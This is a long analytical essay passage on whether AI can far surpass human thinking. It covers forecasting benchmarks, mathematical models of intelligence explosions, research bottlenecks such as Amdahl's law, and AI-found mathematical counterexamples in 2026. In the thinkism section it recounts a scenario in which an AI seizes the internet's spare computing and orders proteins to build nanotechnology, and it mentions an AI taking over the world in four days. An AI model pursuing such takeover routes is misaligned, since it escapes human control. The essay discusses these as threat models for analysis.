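In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the ceiling task by task. They think chess is unusual because human limitations are so severe that a machine can go far beyond them. In many other areas, they expect high *irreducible error*, the error that remains however well anyone thinks, because the outcome depends partly on chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

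The usual measure of forecasts shows what they mean. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance *q* of happening and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Better thinking can shrink only the second part. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 40% has an expected score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 30%, has an expected score of 0.21. Even an infinitely intelligent mind would therefore improve on the first forecaster's score by less than 5%.

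But the true chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Once a coin has landed, the chance of heads is still 50% for someone who hasn't looked, but it is zero or one for someone who has. So a forecaster who finds more information can also lower the irreducible part. Chaotic systems such as the weather limit how far this goes. If small measurement errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about ten days. The returns are again logarithmic, with measurement as the scarce input.

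Forecasting is a good test of the essay's prediction, because thousands of questions have since had clear answers. The main benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, or about one year of AI progress. The institute projected that the models would catch up around November 2026.

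They seem to have done so early. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement than extrapolating a data series.

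The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses statistics to adjust for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people as they were in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warns that the adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

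Contests on new questions avoid this weakness. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If both sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so merely adding forecasters did not help.

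Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. Winning one open tournament involves a lot of luck, but an AI win would have been very unlikely two years earlier.

AI might match the best human forecasters because both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or because AI is still improving and is currently at the human level. The Metaculus scores barely changed between spring and summer, which fits the first explanation, but a single season is far too short to tell.

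Market prices provide some evidence for a limit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and that price is already a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 human and AI entries tested by August had reliably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse than if they had copied it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander expects the sign of superhuman forecasting to be AI systems making enormous profits on prediction markets, which would require them to beat the price. But an AI that can't beat the market may be close only to the limit of what can be forecast from the information traders have now.

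AI caught up in forecasting because its speed roughly makes up for its weaker judgement. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse, but a model can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. If a week means 40 working hours, the model is 80 times faster. For one question, an AI system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

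De Neufville also thinks that AI forecasters are well short of their ceiling, since some of their faults are simple, such as being unable to read certain web pages. Their human opponents already use AI to find information, so these contests partly measure how much a person can still add.

### Gains below the ceiling

One reply to Chollet argues that AI could still transform the economy even if people are near the limit of individual thinking. Building more machines is much easier than increasing the human population, so the total amount of thinking can keep growing. This gain comes from thinking in parallel and doesn't require the quality of thinking to improve.

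AI could also collect practical knowledge that no single person has. Zeiss's skill with mirrors lies in many small tricks that its employees use every day, often without noticing, and each employee knows different ones. Nobody could write them all down. A system that watched the whole factory through cameras and sensors might learn such tricks and suggest improvements much faster than people could, though each suggestion would still need a trial on the factory floor.

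The same reply proposes that parts of nature may follow regularities that are too complicated for people to grasp or explain but that a machine could still use. Its main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking, with little success, for simple laws that would let a computer converse, and then language models learned to do it from examples. If economies or turbulent fluids work the same way, AI could predict and control things that people never will. External tools would not let people keep up, because people could not divide such regularities into pieces small enough to tell each other.

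It is uncertain whether other fields resemble language. Language models had an enormous amount of text to learn from, but economists have only a few hundred national economies to study and can't rerun any of them. Weather is more encouraging, because GraphCast forecasts it well without solving the equations of the atmosphere.

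## Do logarithmic returns rule out an intelligence explosion?

Logarithmic returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Under logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of intelligence, so an AI that improves itself needs ten times as much effective compute for each step as for the last. But each step also makes the AI better at finding the next one. An explosion requires this gain in ability to outpace the growing need for compute.

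### Thorstad's case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the proponents' prediction about growth, which is that the intelligence of self-improving machines will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He thinks they have badly underestimated how strong that claim is.

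Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. World population also seemed to follow a hyperbola for part of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But by 2019 the United Nations expected world population to level off at around 11 billion.

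Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AIs doing research might have better memories and learn faster than people, but they too would have to look for the harder ideas that remain.

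Bottlenecks also limit speedups. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. Hardware has physical and financial limits too. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence may grow only logarithmically with computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people will find hard to believe. Thorstad also points to the records that Thompson and his colleagues collected for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponentially more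 computing brought roughly steady gains. If intelligence grows that slowly, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing, and hyperbolic growth would require even faster growth.

This is a good argument against anyone who equates intelligence with transistors, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion. A 33-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings, and those doublings, along with a great deal of new software, took computers from the pocket calculator to ChatGPT. Thorstad reasonably asks proponents to say what "orders of magnitude more intelligent" means. But without an agreed scale, it is equally unclear what it means to say that intelligence has grown too slowly.

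### Each machine designs the next

Thorstad examines in detail two arguments for an intelligence explosion, one by Chalmers and one by Bostrom. Chalmers builds on Good's idea that each machine can design a more intelligent one. He argues that after enough generations, there will be a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because if each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by almost 14,000.

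Chalmers acknowledges that this could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would then continue indefinitely, but no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the one that started the series.

The choice of scale can also make the argument fail. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, each 10% improvement adds about 0.1 points, so a hundred of them add fewer than ten points. The machines have the same abilities whichever scale is used. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary sense of when one thing is much more intelligent than another.

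He also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. Other abilities will explode too if they rise along with it, which seems more likely for scientific reasoning than for, say, wisdom.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin, however. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also at least as intelligent as he was but far less able to design a computer, so design ability and intelligence aren't the same thing.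 Both objections seem right, and one early success can't show that a pattern will last for a hundred generations.

Thorstad is less convincing about Bostrom, who describes the rate of improvement as design effort divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Hyperbolic growth requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that it does, assuming that capacity kept doubling under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in effort, so recalcitrance must have been rising.

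Whether it rose depends once more on the unit. The effort per additional *doubling* of the transistor count rose 18-fold, but the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Bostrom is nearly right if intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors, and Thorstad is right if it grows in proportion to the number of doublings.

### What human intelligence cost

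In his paper, Yudkowsky formalises the sceptic's position. An AI that invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself gets a return of log(*w*). If it reinvests that return, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first two returns are 6.908 and 6.915, and later returns barely change, so the AI stops improving almost as soon as it starts.

Yudkowsky replies that human evolution did not follow this pattern. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Over about five million years, evolution turned *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, into modern humans by improving neural "algorithms" and enlarging the brain. This did not require a brain a hundred times larger, nor did each improvement take ten times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky thinks this counts against any theory in which steady gains in intelligence always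 need exponentially more hardware.

He finds another clue in how brain size changed during human evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation gives it a better algorithm, which does the same thinking with less energy. If further thinking is worth little, natural selection should then favour a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms apparently made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as people may spend more on lighting when more efficient lamps make light better value.

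Yudkowsky admits that none of this reveals much about the shape of the curve. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so brains could have stopped growing because more thinking no longer brought enough benefit. Difficult births may also have limited the size of babies' heads. And natural selection rewards surviving offspring rather than good ideas: von Neumann, for example, had one child.

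A sceptic can give a stronger answer by counting effective compute instead of brain size. If evolution made each gram of brain 25 times as productive and the brain four times as large, effective compute rose a hundredfold. Yudkowsky's reply therefore counts against the claim that intelligence needs exponentially more *hardware*, but intelligence could still grow with the logarithm of hardware and software combined.

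Natural selection was also separate from the brains it changed, so it did not get better at improving them as they improved, whereas an AI that redesigns itself might get better at redesigning as it improves.

### One logarithm, three outcomes

Suppose, then, that the sceptic is right and

I = ln C

where I is intelligence and C is effective compute. Multiplying C by about 2.7 adds one point of intelligence, however large C already is. What happens next depends on how quickly an AI of a given intelligence can increase C. Because I is the logarithm of C, its growth is the percentage growth of C:

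dI/dt = (1/C) × dC/dt

In the least favourable case, intelligence adds effective compute in fixed amounts:

dC/dt = kI

Here *k* is a constant. An AI with twice the intelligence adds twice as much compute per year, but each year's addition soon becomes tiny compared with the total. *C* grows only slightly faster than linearly with time, and *I* grows roughly like ln *t*. This is close to the fizzle that Yudkowsky describes.

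Discoveries often come as percentages, though, as the economist Michael Webb said of better materials for chips. If intelligence determines the percentage, then

dC/dt = kCI

so dI/dt = kI. Intelligence now grows exponentially, as I₀e^(kt), where I₀ is its starting value. Effective compute is the exponential of that, so it grows *doubly* exponentially. It is always finite, but it eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential.

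In the third case, each extra point of intelligence multiplies the pace of research by a constant factor:

dC/dt = kC × e^(aI)

with *a* above zero. This gives dI/dt = k × e^(aI), whose solution is

I = I₀ − (1/a) × ln(1 − t/T), where T = e^(−aI₀)/(ak)

At time T, the expression inside the logarithm reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite, along with effective compute.

The table starts each case with an intelligence of 10 that is rising by one point a year, and sets *a* to 0.1.

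| Years | dC/dt = kI | dC/dt = kCI | dC/dt = kC × e^(aI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| 9 | 12.4 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 27.2 | Infinite |

After nine years, effective compute has grown about 11-fold in the first case, two-million-fold in the second and ten-billion-fold in the third, even though all three have the same logarithmic returns. The second and third are nearly impossible to tell apart for the first five years.

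The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* why the logarithm can't prevent a singularity. When a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so if one becomes infinite by a certain date, the other does too. Taking the logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a vertical asymptote. Switching to a scale with a maximum can remove it. For example, if the average time between a system's failures becomes infinite, its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord doesn't expect anything to become infinite in practice. The equations would stop fitting before then, though perhaps only after fitting well over an enormous range.

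The third case looks extravagant, with intelligence in an exponent. But e^(aI) is the same thing as Cᵃ, so the equation can also be written as

dC/dt = k × C^(1+a)

This means only that the percentage growth of effective compute rises as some power of effective compute, and any power above zero is enough. An AI could meet that condition by using its extra compute to run more copies of itself, even if the copies were no cleverer.

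### When the researchers are software

Economists usually model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and delta (δ) is their basic productivity. Lambda (λ), the duplication parameter, is again below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β.

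If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, percentage growth keeps falling. Jones argues that growth was steady in the past because better technology supported more people, and so more researchers.

AI could make that link much tighter. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and H a fixed stock of hardware. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = H × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

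dA/dt = δ × H^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the third growth case, with *a* equal to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas being harder to find, and growth reaches infinity in finite time. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ideas get harder to find whether β is 0.3 or 0.7. If β is 0.3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so efficiency grows a thousandfold in just under three years and, in the equation, becomes infinite about a year later. If β is 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the same thousandfold growth takes ten years.

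### More researchers or faster ones?

Lambda determines how much progress increases with the number of researchers. If lambda is 0.5, then 100 times as many researchers make only 10 times (100^0.5) as much progress per year, because many of them will be working on the same idea at the same time.

If the whole research community instead runs 100 times faster, the same researchers have the same conversations and duplicate the same amount of each other's work, but they get through a century of it in one calendar year. Progress is 100 times as fast, provided nothing else limits it. In the equation, speed multiplies the entire right-hand side, so the exponent λ doesn't apply to it.

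This changes the condition for an explosion. Suppose that when software becomes twice as efficient, the AIs run twice as fast and their number stays the same. Then

dA/dt ∝ A × A^(1−β) = A^(2−β)

and growth becomes explosive whenever β is below 1, whatever λ is. In the example with β at 0.7, extra copies led to slower and slower doublings. With extra speed, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity in under three years.

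Developers can't always make this exchange, because a gain in efficiency may let a chip serve twice as many users without generating text much faster for any of them. Laboratory equipment and training runs also won't speed up just because the researchers do. Still, if λ is well below 1, estimates based on adding human researchers will understate what faster AIs could do.

### How hard is AI software to improve?

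In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate whether software could improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. They imagine that AI has taken over all AI research and that hardware stays fixed.

Their toy model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

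Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In Jones's terms, *r* is λ/β, and an explosion requires *r* to be above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* from past data by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
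| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider more relevant than the other four specific fields, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure compares efficiency growth of 28% a year with growth of about 7% in programming jobs and computer science degrees, a very rough measure of effort.

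Forethought's best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements that these figures miss, such as new abilities. But while software was improving, researchers were also getting more hardware every year to test their ideas on. With the hardware fixed, the guess falls to between 0.5 and 2, which allows for either outcome. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say nobody can be confident either way.

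Software progress could be dramatic even if it fizzles. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. The paper compares this with the recent pace of improvement in the best AI systems from hardware and software together. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Training time is another obstacle, because the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If new methods make training 30 times as efficient, developers could use part of the gain to train a model ten times as large and the rest to finish in a third of the time. They argue that as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, runs could eventually take almost no time.

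### The time around the loop

Getting shorter each time isn't quite enough. Ord points out that growth equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. Researchers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no singularity. Only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each makes only a finite improvement, even if every model squares the ability of the one before. For ability to become infinite in finite time, the generation times must have a finite sum, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 series of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on do.

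The practical difference may be small at first. Suppose the *n*th training run takes 2/*n* months, so the first takes two months, the second one month, and the third two-thirds of a month. This produces no singularity, but developers would complete more than 200 runs in the first year and about 90,000 within two years.

Yudkowsky illustrates how much the generation time matters with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

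Some AI improvement loops are very short. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord thinks the quick loops will soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes, and that the slower ones will each have a minimum length.

He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortens the loop. When the loop can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it would level off as AI approaches some limit. For example, if each loop improves AI by 10%, shortening the loop from a year to a week would make AI improve about 140-fold a year instead of 10%.

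Ord concludes that such feedback would most naturally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speedup in research from AI would bring a decade of progress each year.

He also warns against inferring too much from short-run data. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Whether growth is heading for a singularity depends on the whole curve, including future growth that nobody has observed yet.

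### Better researchers as well as more of them

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the way Jones's equation adds up researchers. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

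Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks and gives AI two ways to improve. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The tasks are only partial substitutes for each other, so extra work on one can't fully make up for too little on another.

An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency rises, AI needs less computing for the tasks it can already do, but the pace of research is still limited by how fast people do the rest. An AI that becomes more capable without becoming more efficient can do more tasks, but it has to spread the same computing across all of them.

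For each, Tadepalli calculates a return that must be above 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These are continuous yearly growth rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. The capability return is based on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. In this calculation, software accounts for 46% of that growth, and each doubling automates an estimated 60% or so of the work that people still have to do. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

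To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The median capability return in the simulations was only 2.01, because the ranges include many values less favourable than those in the main estimate. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely to be the obstacle. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

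Tadepalli says explicitly that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data come from different periods. The model also holds hardware and human staff fixed, leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and assumes AI never automates research completely. If an AI became better than any person at choosing what to work on, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task.

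An efficiency return just above 1 would also produce a rather slow explosion. Suppose λ is 0.5, which makes β about 0.47, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If the gains go into running more copies, each doubling takes only 2% less time than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes about four and a half years. If they go into running the same number of AIs faster, each doubling takes 31% less time, and the thousandfold improvement takes about 19 months. The 19-month estimate holds only if experiments and training runs speed up as much as the researchers do.

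## Where does thinking stop being the limit on progress?

Faster thinking doesn't usually speed up experiments or training runs. Cells, for example, divide at the same rate however quickly a researcher plans the next experiment. As thinking gets faster, waiting for results takes up a larger share of a project's total time.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

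1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A 1,000-day project might involve 900 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for experiments. A mind running 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in 0.9 days but still wait 100 days for the experiments, so the project would take 100.9 days, about a tenth as long. A mind running a million times faster would save less than one more day.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
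|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

An hour of the fast mind's thought is as useful as it ever was, but the mind spends nearly all of its time waiting. Anyone who saw only the finishing dates might therefore wrongly conclude that the returns to thinking were very low.

The fast mind could work on other projects in the meantime. With only 0.9 days of thinking per project, it could keep about 110 going at once and finish more than one a day, if it had enough laboratories. But Amdahl's law still limits how soon each project can finish, and therefore how fast a series of dependent projects can go. Ten projects that each need the previous one's result would take the fast mind almost three years, compared with 27 years at normal speed.

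The law also assumes that the fast mind needs the same experiments as the slow one, and that those experiments take just as long. Most of the disagreement over bottlenecks is about that assumption.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) that believers in a singularity confuse intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing in 2045 and thinks "not much" would happen the next day.

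Kelly was answering a scenario from the Singularity Institute, the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. In it, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It then orders custom proteins by email. The proteins arrive two days later and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

Kelly objects that no amount of thinking will reveal how cells age, because nobody has the necessary data and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they imitate, but researchers still have to test them against the real thing at its own pace. Kelly accepts that AI could speed up discovery significantly, and expects a superhuman AI to ask questions that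 no person would. In terms of Amdahl's law, he thinks *f* is small in much of science.

AlphaFold has since largely achieved one step of the scenario, solving protein folding, though self-assembling nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so Kelly was right that thinking needs data. But enough data already existed, and people had not known how to use it.

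The futurist Michael Anissimov replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013), arguing that people often fail to discover things well within their reach. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first famous flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built a bronze astronomical calculator with about 30 gears around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex again for more than 1,400 years.

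These examples are stronger evidence for the value of better thinking than for the value of faster thinking. People in the ancient world had many centuries to think of a balloon, and as far as anyone knows, none of them did.

Anissimov also argues that discoveries may need less data than people assume. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one familiar face out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, whereas learning a new face takes far more.

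Scientists can sometimes reduce the number of experiments they need by choosing them well. An experiment with a yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information, so twenty perfectly chosen experiments could in theory pick out the right hypothesis from a million. Testing the hypotheses one at a time would take about half a million experiments on average. Choosing experiments well is probably the best way for a fast thinker to get around Amdahl's limit, because it can spend its long waits working out which experiment would be most informative. But real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and the right hypothesis may not be among those considered.

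Anissimov also proposes making experiments faster and smaller, and running more of them at once. He describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This works well for chemical reactions that take minutes, but it helps less with ageing, because mice take about two years to grow old no matter how many are studied at once.

### Investment in the slowest part

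Yudkowsky thinks fields differ greatly in how much they depend on equipment. He writes that if astronomers thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because the researchers' thinking is almost the only thing that takes time.

He suggests testing whether equipment limits research by checking whether it sits idle. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their largest instruments, but most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which means equipment can't be what limits those laboratories.

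This is true at human speed, but the spare capacity is small compared with the speedups under debate. A laboratory open for 40 of the week's 168 hours could use its equipment about four times as much. If its researchers thought a thousand times faster, it would soon be as short of equipment as any observatory.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that investment moves to whatever is slowest. Nobody can now buy a faster brain for a researcher, so there has been little reason to build instruments that work faster than researchers can think. If thinking became fast and cheap, money would go into better sensors, robots and laboratories.

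Moving budget from thinking to experiments could make a large difference. Suppose the 1,000-day project spends 90% of its budget on thinking and 10% on experiments. Once thinking is a thousand times faster, the managers could spend 80% on experiments, eight times as much as before. If that made the experiments eight times as fast, they would take 12.5 days. The thinking, with less than a quarter of its former budget, would take about four days. The project would finish about 60 times faster, compared with ten times if the managers kept the original budget split.

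Money can't speed up everything in proportion, however. Yudkowsky points out that new instruments take much longer to build than a better algorithm takes to write, which he thinks could slow an intelligence explosion. He also imagines a very fast AI that takes over the world in four days but experiences the wait for its custom-ordered proteins as 20,000 years.

### Mathematics in 2026

If thinking is the main limit on progress in mathematics, then better or faster artificial thinkers should make a difference there early on, as they did in 2026.

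In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problem among the ten most important that Erdős left.

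By July, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

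On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved linear transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. An internal model found a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

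Faster thinking alone can't explain these results. As late as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models seemed to have memorised every known fact without making a single discovery. Those models already wrote much faster than people, and chips did not become thousands of times faster over the following year, so something else must have changed.

The number of attempts may have mattered, especially since all three results are disproofs. People who believe a conjecture have little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample, whereas a company can have an AI try many unpromising ideas. But Tao's remark suggests that blind search would not have found the Jacobian counterexample. The model needed a reasonable chance of success on each attempt, which depends on the quality of its thinking. If training raises that chance from one in a billion to one in a thousand,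 5,000 independent attempts go from almost certain failure to a 99% chance of success, though an observer might credit the number of attempts rather than the training.

A good test would be to give an AI model from early 2025 a very large budget for the same problems. It would not have seen the solutions in training, so if it failed, that would be strong evidence that the newer models think better and don't just try more often.

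Discovery has sped up in some fields where equipment is cheap, but not clearly in others. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records in several areas up to August. Discovery sped up most in software security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported 39 vulnerabilities by 5 August, compared with six in all of 2025. METR found that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up too, but by less. It found no clear change in software optimisation, which includes making chess programs stronger and training small AI models faster.

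This suggests that slow experiments are not the only obstacle, because a computer can test an optimisation quickly. METR suggests this may be because companies keep their best methods secret, spend more on finding security flaws, or have models that happen to be worse at optimisation.

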